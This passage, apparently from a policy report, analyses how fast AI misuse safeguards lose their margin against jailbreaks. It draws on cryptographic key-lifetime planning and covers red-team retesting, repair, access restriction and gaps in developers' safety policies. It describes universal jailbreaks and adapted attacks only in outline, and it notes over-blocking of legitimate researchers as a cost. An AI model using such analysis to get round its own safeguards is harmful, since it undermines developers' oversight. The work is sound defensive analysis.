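A developer that knows a safeguard's margin and how fast it is shrinking can estimate when the safeguard will stop being sufficient. Let C be the evasion cost today and W the tolerated cost. If C halves every h months and W stays fixed, the evasion cost after t months is C × 2^(−t/h). It reaches W, and the safeguard stops deterring, after

t = h × log2(C/W) months.

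The logarithm is the number of times the evasion cost can halve before it falls to the tolerated cost. With a margin of 8, for example, it can halve three times.

The table applies the formula with C = $14,000, FAR.AI's lower bound for the two models it could not break. The 3.2-month halving time matches the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI. The other two halving times are the UK AI Security Institute's doubling times for the length of hacking tasks. The first two tolerated costs are invented, and the third is the novices' budget limit in Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

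| Tolerated cost | Margin | Halving every 3.2 months | Halving every 4.7 months | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 14 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| $5,000 | 2.8 | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| $30,000 | 0.47 | Already insufficient | Already insufficient | Already insufficient |

These figures are not forecasts. The $14,000 is a lower bound from a limited test that left out adaptive attacks, so the true cost could be far higher or far lower.

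The halving times are uncertain too. The price trend covers only computing, and the other two rates are scenarios, because nobody has shown that evading safeguards gets easier as fast as hacking ability grows.

The formula shows which mistakes matter most. If attackers will tolerate a cost of $2,000 instead of the assumed $1,000, the safeguard expires one halving time sooner, which is between three and eight months. If the developer assumes that costs halve every eight months when they halve every 3.2, it sets the expiry date 18 months too late. A developer with a large margin should therefore probably put more effort into measuring how fast costs fall than into estimating what attackers will tolerate.

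The tolerated cost may also rise as the model becomes more useful. If it doubles every g months, the formula becomes

t = log2(C/W) / (1/h + 1/g).

A safeguard with a margin of 14 lasts about 30 months if the cost of evading it halves every eight months, but only about 18 if the cost attackers will tolerate also doubles every 12 months.

### How cryptographers date their keys

Cryptographers have been setting expiry dates for decades. An encryption key is a secret number, and a longer key takes more computing to find. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) works out how long a key has to be to stay safe until a given year. The answer depends on how long the information must stay secret, how hard an attack must be to count as infeasible, how fast attackers' computing power grows, and how fast code-breaking methods improve.

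The required difficulty of an attack is the counterpart of tolerated cost, and it is just as hard to know. Lenstra and Verheul estimated it indirectly, from the last year in which a user would have trusted DES, an American encryption standard from 1977. Their default was 1982. Breaking DES took about 500,000 "Mips Years", a measure of computing work. To scale this figure to later years, they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. On those assumptions, an attack in 2020 had to take about 294 trillion Mips Years to be as far out of reach as breaking DES was in 1982.

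For RSA, a widely used form of encryption, they also assumed that code-breaking methods become twice as effective every 18 months. On these assumptions, an RSA key of 1,028 bits would be long enough until 2002 and one of 2,054 bits until 2023.

Together, the assumptions imply that the margin of an unchanged RSA key halves about every 8.4 months, which is close to the slowest scenario for AI safeguards. RSA's users could still plan decades ahead, because lengthening the key from 1,028 to 2,054 bits makes it about a billion times harder to break. The longer key takes more computation to use, but it doesn't turn away any legitimate users. AI developers have no comparable way to strengthen a safeguard.

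Lenstra and Verheul also did not assume that published attacks were the best available. They tell a story about Mike Wiener, who presented a design for a million-dollar machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Someone then offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85 per cent of the cost. FAR.AI took most of its attack techniques from public sources, so a developer relying on its results should allow for better private techniques.

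The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turns such estimates into schedules for government agencies. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of one schedule, give each method a status:

- "Acceptable" methods are approved for use.
- "Deprecated" methods carry some risk, and the owner of the data must decide whether to accept it.
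- "Disallowed" methods are no longer permitted for protecting data.
- "Legacy use" permits a method only for handling data that it already protects, such as decrypting old files.

NIST has retired Triple DES, a strengthened successor to DES. Since 2024, it has disallowed the standard for encrypting new data but still lets agencies use it to decrypt old data.

AI developers could copy the "deprecated" status instead of calling a safeguard sufficient until it fails. They could mark a safeguard as deprecated once its safety margin falls below, say, two, and require a named person to accept the risk of continuing to use it.

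The draft also attaches a condition to a date. NIST had planned to require stronger public-key encryption and signatures from 2031. Barker and Roginsky proposed only to deprecate the weaker keys then, because these did not seem to be in "imminent danger" and organisations could move straight to methods that resist quantum computers. The stronger keys would become mandatory if practical attacks on the weaker ones appeared. A date for an AI safeguard needs a similar condition, because attackers may not improve at the expected rate.

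### The discoveries of December 2026

On October 27, 2026, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its final timetable for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used methods, at every approved key size after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow the vulnerable public-key methods after 2035.

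Five weeks later, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Both companies had expected to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

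In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His reading is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe these curves as broken.

If he is right, the smooth projection was wrong by a wide margin. Lenstra and Verheul made two estimates for elliptic curves, one assuming no progress in code-breaking and a more cautious one assuming progress as fast as for RSA. Even on the cautious estimate, a 256-bit key would have lasted until 2044. They warned that "a single bright idea" might make a popular system far weaker than expected, as had happened in the 1980s, when a new type of attack suddenly broke one popular family of systems.

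According to the companies' statement, the weaknesses "have always existed". The mathematics did not get weaker in 2026, so the best possible attack had always cost less than anyone realised. Similarly, an AI safeguard's measured evasion cost is the cost of the best attack that testers know about, and a cheaper one may already exist undiscovered. A formula that starts from the measured cost can't allow for an attack that nobody has found.

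There was another jump that year. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use, but it shows that even a recent design, built for a stronger class of attacker, can lose much of its margin in a single step.

In an invented example, discoveries that wipe out a safeguard's whole margin arrive at random, once every two years on average. The chance of reaching the expiry date without one is about 60 per cent if the date is 12 months away, 47 per cent at 18 months and 28 per cent at 30. To be 90 per cent confident that no such discovery has happened, the developer would have to recheck the safeguard after about two and a half months. The developer would therefore do best to treat the date from the formula as the latest the safeguard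 could last if the estimates behind it are right, and to set a much earlier date for checking whether it still holds.

After the discoveries, NIST (2026) told organisations to move faster to the new methods and cryptographers to "re-evaluate projections". It remained confident in its new standards, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect them. NIST had finished the first of those standards by 2024, so organisations already had a replacement when the discoveries were announced. Having it ready saved more time than a better forecast would have. Early work on decoys had helped the United States in much the same way when the Soviet Union built missile defences.

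An encryption key has to last as long as the secret it protects, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they find a way to break the key. A safeguard on a hosted AI model only has to last until the company replaces it, because a refused request leaves an attacker nothing to unlock later. Open-weight models are the exception, since the attacker already has a copy and can wait for a better way to remove the safeguard.

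### What a larger margin costs

Turning the formula round gives the margin that a safeguard needs to last L months, which is 2^(L/h).

| Time the safeguard must last | Halving every 3.2 months | Halving every 4.7 months | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 13 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 169 | 34 | 8 |

Doubling the lifetime squares the required margin. A developer could probably reach a margin of 3.6 against many attackers, but could not reach 169 against anyone willing to spend much.

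One drawback of a larger safety margin is that it costs money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It also reports that every weakness it found in the other models was to a known class of attack that already has a defence. A developer with a weak safeguard may therefore be able to increase its margin fairly cheaply at first by copying its competitors, while a company that already leads has to invent its own improvements.

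The other part falls on legitimate users. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that rodents carry, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article doesn't report how many researchers were affected or for how long, so the case shows that over-blocking can affect people doing urgent work, but not how often it does.

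In an invented example, a company receives a million biology questions a week, 100 of them from people who want help with a weapon. Its filter stops 90 of the 100 but also blocks 0.5 per cent of legitimate questions, or about 5,000. A stricter setting stops 99 but blocks 3 per cent, or about 30,000. The stricter setting therefore blocks nearly 2,800 more legitimate questions for each extra harmful one it stops.

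The stricter filter lets through one harmful question in 100 instead of one in ten. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, so the evasion cost is ten times as high. That adds between 11 and 27 months to the safeguard's life, depending on the rate of decline. The 25,000 extra refusals a week might be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but would be hard to justify to prevent scam emails.

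Refusals can also make an attack more damaging. Some people who ask about dangerous pathogens are developing vaccines and medicines, and slowing their work leaves the public less protected if an attacker succeeds. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, this raises D, the expected damage from a successful attempt. A stricter filter could therefore increase total risk even though it makes the model harder to misuse.

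The Next Web is too pessimistic in calling this balancing act "structural, not solvable", because it assumes that a company has to treat every user alike. A company that checks identities could give a public-health laboratory access to answers that it refuses to anonymous users. It would need to approve the laboratory before the outbreak, so that the laboratory does not have to apply for access during it.

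### Three policies

A developer can keep a thin safety margin and repair the safeguard quickly, build a thick margin, or restrict who can use the dangerous abilities. The table compares these policies using invented margins and assumes that the cost of evading the safeguard halves every 4.7 months.

| | Thin margin, fast repair | Thick margin | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | 1.5 | 14 | 1.5 for anyone with access |
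| Life without repair | Under 3 months | 18 months | Under 3 months for anyone with access |
| After a new method cuts evasion cost by two-thirds | Margin of 0.5, so it fails at once | Margin of 4.7, which lasts another 10 months | Fails, but only people with access can take advantage |
| Who bears most of the cost | The staff who find and fix weaknesses | Legitimate users whose questions look dangerous | Legitimate users without approval |

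With a thin margin, the company refuses the fewest legitimate requests. If it renews the safeguard every month, the evasion cost needs to be only about 24 per cent above the tolerated cost, even in the fastest scenario. Thin margins with frequent renewal suit scams and other misuse that brings gains gradually, but not misuse that needs only one set of instructions, and they work only if the company notices breaches.

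A large margin protects against failures that the company does not notice, and it can absorb a moderate jump in attackers' abilities, but no margin will absorb every jump. For example, a discovery that cut the evasion cost by 99 per cent would reduce a margin of 14 to 0.14. Cisco, a network-equipment company, tested 15 models from five developers and got past their safeguards in 8 to 88 per cent of attempts, according to The Next Web. Cisco's head of AI threat research concluded that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

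Extra margin also helps less when attackers will soon have another model to use. For hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up within about four to seven months. A margin of 4.5 would last seven months even in the fastest scenario, so a developer gains little by refusing more legitimate requests to raise the margin to 14. The case for a large margin is much stronger in biology, where one successful attack could do far more harm and nobody has published a comparable lag.

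Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, and it lets a company answer approved specialists more freely. A company can restrict only some abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. That kept most of the product on sale, which matters to a company preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same commercial pressure could push a company to widen access before its safeguards are ready.

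Approved users can still misuse a model, or have their passwords stolen by someone who will. Restrictions also shut out small hospitals and independent researchers, who may find it hardest to prove that they need access. The protection lasts only until a comparable model is available elsewhere, so a developer should base the expiry date on competitors' releases as well as attacks on its own model.

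For most hacking and fraud, a thin margin with fast repair seems best, provided the company actively searches for breaches. For biological weapons, a thick margin for the public seems better because repair may come too late, combined with separate access for verified researchers so that people working to prevent outbreaks aren't refused.

Anthropic and OpenAI are combining several of these measures for the cryptographic weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should become less important as organisations replace the vulnerable methods, because attackers will put less effort into attacking a method that few people use. Faster replacement therefore keeps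 the safeguards sufficient for longer, without requiring the models to refuse any more requests. However, some organisations may take until 2035 to replace the methods, and old recorded messages will remain worth decrypting for as long as their contents are valuable.

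## Retesting and repairing a safeguard after release

A safeguard can fail before its estimated expiry date, because someone may find a better attack the day after the last test. A developer therefore has to keep testing for as long as the model is available, and decide in advance what to do when an attack succeeds. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies. The first is to release the model only if tests put the risk below the limit. The other two apply after release and amount to four steps:

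1. Keep a red team searching for ways past the safeguards.
2. Use its results to forecast the risk over the time a response would take, which is one month in the example.
3. Repair the safeguards before the forecast risk crosses the limit.
4. If repair fails, restrict access to the model.

### Keeping a red team working

The red team in the example can spend months on a single line of attack. The developer pays large sums for success and makes sure nobody on the team owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might not want to find a weakness just before a launch. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, because a developer that tests only occasionally has to guess what happened between tests.

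Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately. During the main test, the developer bans nobody, but adds time to a tester's score whenever the tester would have lost an account. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. They think the developer needs to run this second test only once for each set of identity checks. That seems too generous, because attackers can get better at evading identity checks just as they can at evading filters, so an old estimate of how long a ban delays them also goes out of date.

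Continuous testing has recently become much faster. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed an automated red team for its biological-weapons filters in October 2026. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

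A company with such a system could retest its filters within two days of every change. However, the comparison covers only biology, and Anthropic evaluated its own work. Attackers with a similar tool could also cut the time needed to find a jailbreak from weeks to days. They would still have to build the tool and, presumably unlike Anthropic, avoid bans while running it.

### How early to act

To check whether one month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still had months of work to do after the jailbreak appeared.

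A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak. If noticing took ten weeks, the developer would act too late even though it kept its promise to respond within a month. The three months come from example settings, not measurements, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract new attackers. A widely reported jailbreak probably would attract some, which would leave the developer less time.

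Gradual decline also calls for early action. If a developer does nothing after a test, its next chance to notice a problem comes at the next test, and repair then takes another month. The margin has to last through both periods. If the evasion cost halves every h months, the developer should act as soon as the margin falls to

2^((months between tests + months to respond) / h).

The table assumes one month to respond and uses the same three rates of decline as the expiry dates.

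| Time between tests | Halving every 3.2 months | Halving every 4.7 months | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 month | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A developer that tests twice a year and finds a margin of 1.5 is already late at all three rates. With monthly tests, the same margin would be enough at the two slower rates and borderline at the fastest.

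A full repair may take longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw, so a developer also needs a stopgap. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its safety policy includes such a plan, dated October 2024. If the company can't patch a jailbreak immediately, it will change the model's instructions to reinforce the restrictions while it retrains its filters and tests them against the new attack. A developer that has never repaired a safeguard in a month has little reason to believe that it can, and Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release.

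### The first claim to fail

A safety case divides one large claim, that the risk is below the limit, into smaller claims that people can check. If some attackers suddenly acquired a method the red team lacks, the first claim to fail would probably be that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual attackers. A mediocre attacker with the new method could outperform a skilled tester.

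Other claims depend on that one. If it failed, the red team's results would no longer give a cautious estimate of the effort evasion takes, so the estimate of current risk and the forecast would both be too low. The developer could still keep its promise to correct problems within a month of identifying them, but that wouldn't help here, because the developer would not have identified this problem.

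One claim is meant to hold in this situation: even if the safeguards suddenly stop working, risk will stay below the limit for at least another month. The claim relies on how long a harmful project takes, not on how good the red team is, so a developer worried about sudden jumps should scrutinise it most closely. It could still fail if a better model shortened the project or if many more people attempted it.

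Clymer and colleagues word their last claim in two ways. Their summary claims that safeguards will "maintain effectiveness" throughout the deployment, which a sudden improvement in attacks would disprove. The full safety case claims only that the developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them. The second wording is better because a developer can promise to maintain its own filters, but not that attackers won't improve.

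If the model's own abilities jumped, a different claim would fail first, namely that the model can add serious risk only through the routes the developer has studied. After the discoveries about cryptography in late 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The existing filters may have worked as well as before, but they covered an incomplete list of harms.

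### When repeated repair succeeds

Majumdar and Chavan prove that finding and fixing holes one at a time can succeed under three conditions, even though there always seems to be another hole. Each open hole must have at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, each repair must work, and later updates must preserve the repair.

If there is a fixed, finite number of holes, N, and the minimum chance of finding each one is ε per round, then the chance that any hole is still open after t rounds is at most

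N × (1 − ε)^t.

This falls towards zero as t grows, so the developer eventually closes every hole. About ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to close them all with probability 1 − δ.

In an invented example, a safeguard has 1,000 holes, and each weekly round of testing has a 5 per cent chance of finding any particular one. After 199 weeks, or nearly four years, the developer can be 95 per cent sure of having closed them all. With ten times as many holes, this would take another 46 weeks. If instead the chance of finding each of the original holes were half as large, it would take 397 weeks in total. A few holes that are very hard to find can therefore delay a developer more than thousands of easy ones.

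Repairs that block a whole family of attacks save a lot of time. Suppose that the 1,000 attacks belong to 50 families of 20 and that each test tries one attack at random. Blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 tests on average if each repair blocks only the attack that the tester found, but about 225 if each repair blocks the whole family. Companies don't always block the whole family. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch them, so they adapted the underlying methods. Many of the adapted versions worked.

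Failed repairs delay success but do not prevent it, as long as they do not undo earlier repairs. If half of all repairs fail, the expected wait roughly doubles.

Neglect is more serious. Majumdar and Chavan allow the chance of discovery to fall over time, but not too quickly. If the chance of finding a hole is one in two in the first round, one in three in the second, one in four in the third and so on, the developer will eventually find it. If it is instead one in four, one in nine, one in 16 and so on, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer never will. The chance of discovery could fall this quickly for an older model that stays on sale while the company moves its testers to newer ones.

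### When new holes keep appearing

The set of possible attacks also grows when a developer lets a model read longer documents, hold longer conversations or use new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer can then eventually close each hole without ever having all of them closed at once. For example, if a new hole opens every Monday and the developer closes it on the Friday of the following week, no hole lasts two weeks, but at least one is always open to an attacker who can use any of them.

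A developer can limit this problem by delaying new features until its testers catch up, since any fixed limit on what users can send makes the set of attacks finite again. But there are so many possible messages of even moderate length that the chance of finding any particular one is practically zero, so the developer still depends on repairs that cover whole families of attacks.

Attackers' progress alone adds no holes to an unchanged safeguard, but it makes them more likely to find an existing hole before the developer does. The proof that repair eventually succeeds covers only the state of the safeguard after enough testing. It does not show that the developer will find each hole first, so attackers could exploit many holes before the developer closes them all.

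Reports of real misuse also help the developer fix weaknesses, but each report comes after at least one successful attack. Majumdar and Chavan therefore exclude the initial harm from their guarantee. This exclusion matters far more for biological weapons than for scams.

### Repairs that do not last

Earlier repairs are hard to preserve because developers keep retraining and replacing their models. Majumdar and Chavan cite earlier research in which further training disrupted a model's safety training. They also point out that a safeguard may stop blocking a known attack even if that attack remains in a test database. The developer has to rerun the old attacks after every update and repair the safeguard against any that work again.

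An update can strengthen a model's safeguards in one domain without strengthening them in others. In FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok, Timm and colleagues used attacks chosen by an expert and found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), they found a similar or larger number on Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. A developer that retested only biology would have missed the lack of improvement in the other domains.

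These results could have arisen without Grok's developer losing any old repairs. Some of the attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 may have exploited weaknesses that Grok 4.3 never had, and a more capable model may answer more fully once an attacker gets past its safeguards. Either way, one version's results can be a poor predictor of the next version's, as they were for biology. A developer should therefore repeat the whole test for each version, including the parts that went well last time.

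### Restricting access

If repair fails, the last step is to let fewer people use the AI model. In the uplift model, this reduces the number of attempts per year without changing how hard the safeguard is to evade.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected defenders. Most would-be attackers could not send the model a message, so the restriction did not depend on the company's filters withstanding attack. The restriction lost much of its value once a comparable open-weight model appeared.

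Anthropic imposed that restriction before the public had the model, which is much easier than taking a model away from people who already use it. Claude Fable 5 is closer to the safety case because it was already on sale when US government controls interrupted access in June 2026. Its return with a new filter shows that a widely used model can be taken off the market and brought back with a repair. But the government forced the interruption, so the episode is not evidence that a company would choose to withdraw a profitable model.

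Companies seem more willing to delay a release. Johnson (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that Anthropic was holding back its newest model to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

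Tying the release to progress instead of a fixed date follows the safety case's first policy. But the word "satisfied" is weak because it doesn't commit the company to any particular result. A stronger commitment would specify a test, such as one the safeguard passes if a red team with a given budget can't find a universal jailbreak in a given time.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or restrict it after release, so the safety case has to be convincing without those two steps.

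### What obliges developers to retest

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Most of the retesting commitments in those policies are voluntary, and they concern changes in the model more than changes in attackers.

Anthropic used to schedule full assessments of its models' dangerous abilities every three months. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had forced its teams to value frequency over thoroughness. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, made a larger change by replacing many fixed commitments with public goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had often been unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory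 study was finished.

Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss how effective the safeguards are and cover all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Just before the next report is due, the published assessment could be about seven months old. If the evasion cost halves every 4.7 months, it would have fallen by nearly two-thirds by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August followed the company's first in February, so the interval can reach six months in practice.

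Anthropic's policy requires an earlier analysis if the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also requires one within 30 days of the discovery that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated AI research. A broken safeguard does not trigger an earlier analysis. Anthropic would presumably repair the safeguard long before the next report, but the policy does not require the company to tell the public promptly.

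The policy also commits Anthropic to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced in 2025. This prevents Anthropic from weakening its safeguards below that level, but filters as strong as the 2025 ones could still become inadequate as attackers improve. Anthropic expects to keep jailbreaks difficult to use reliably over long periods, but it doesn't commit to doing so and says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

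Outsiders have a limited role. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomes the reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, asks for it. A separate review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess whether the safeguards worked.

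The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring companies to monitor attackers. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months.

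A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities and the ways people can use it have not changed. For misuse safeguards, this exemption is a mistake, since an unchanged model becomes less safe as attackers improve. The company must still report a weakened justification, but this requirement helps only if the company notices the change.

| Rules | Scheduled review | What requires an earlier update | Main gap |
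|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | A broken safeguard does not trigger an early report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yearly review of the framework | A significant change to a model or to how the company offers it | Better attackers are not a change to the model |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Safety case before general release | Monitoring after release shows a need | The company judges whether there is a need |
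| EU Code of Practice | Every 6 months for the most capable models | Reason to think the justification no longer holds | Exemption for unchanged models |

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework requires it to record conditions when it accepts a risk. OpenAI could close part of its gap by naming a specific red-team result among those conditions. It would then revisit the decision if attacks improved, even if the model stayed the same.

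### Signs that a safeguard has expired

Each claim in a safety case suggests signs to watch for after release. Some of the signs below mean that the safeguard no longer deters the attackers it was built for, while others mean only that the developer's estimate is out of date.

| Sign | What has probably stopped being true |
|---|---|
| A red team finds a universal jailbreak for less than the tolerated cost | The safeguard deters these attackers |
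| A working jailbreak is on sale for less than the tolerated cost | Attackers without skill of their own need much time or money |
| An outsider finds an attack that the red team missed | The red team is at least as good as the attackers |
| An attack that the developer had fixed works again | Repairs last |
| Banned users return sooner than the ban test predicted | Bans cost attackers as much as the estimate assumes |
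| A repair takes longer than the planned month | The developer can act before risk crosses the limit |
| The model gains a dangerous ability that the tests left out | The tests cover the likely routes to harm |
| An equally capable model with weaker safeguards appears | Attackers have to evade this safeguard to get the help |

Either of the first two signs justifies immediate repair, and restriction if repair fails. When an outsider finds a new attack, or an old one works again, the safeguard may still hold against most attackers, but the developer should rerun its tests before relying on any earlier figure. If repair is slow, the developer needs a longer forecast and a larger margin. If a less protected substitute appears, strengthening the safeguard will do little.

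The developer should decide before release which test results would lead it to restrict access to the model, and who has the authority to do so. After release, customers depend on the model and the developer earns money from it, so the people reviewing a worrying result will have strong reasons to call it inconclusive.
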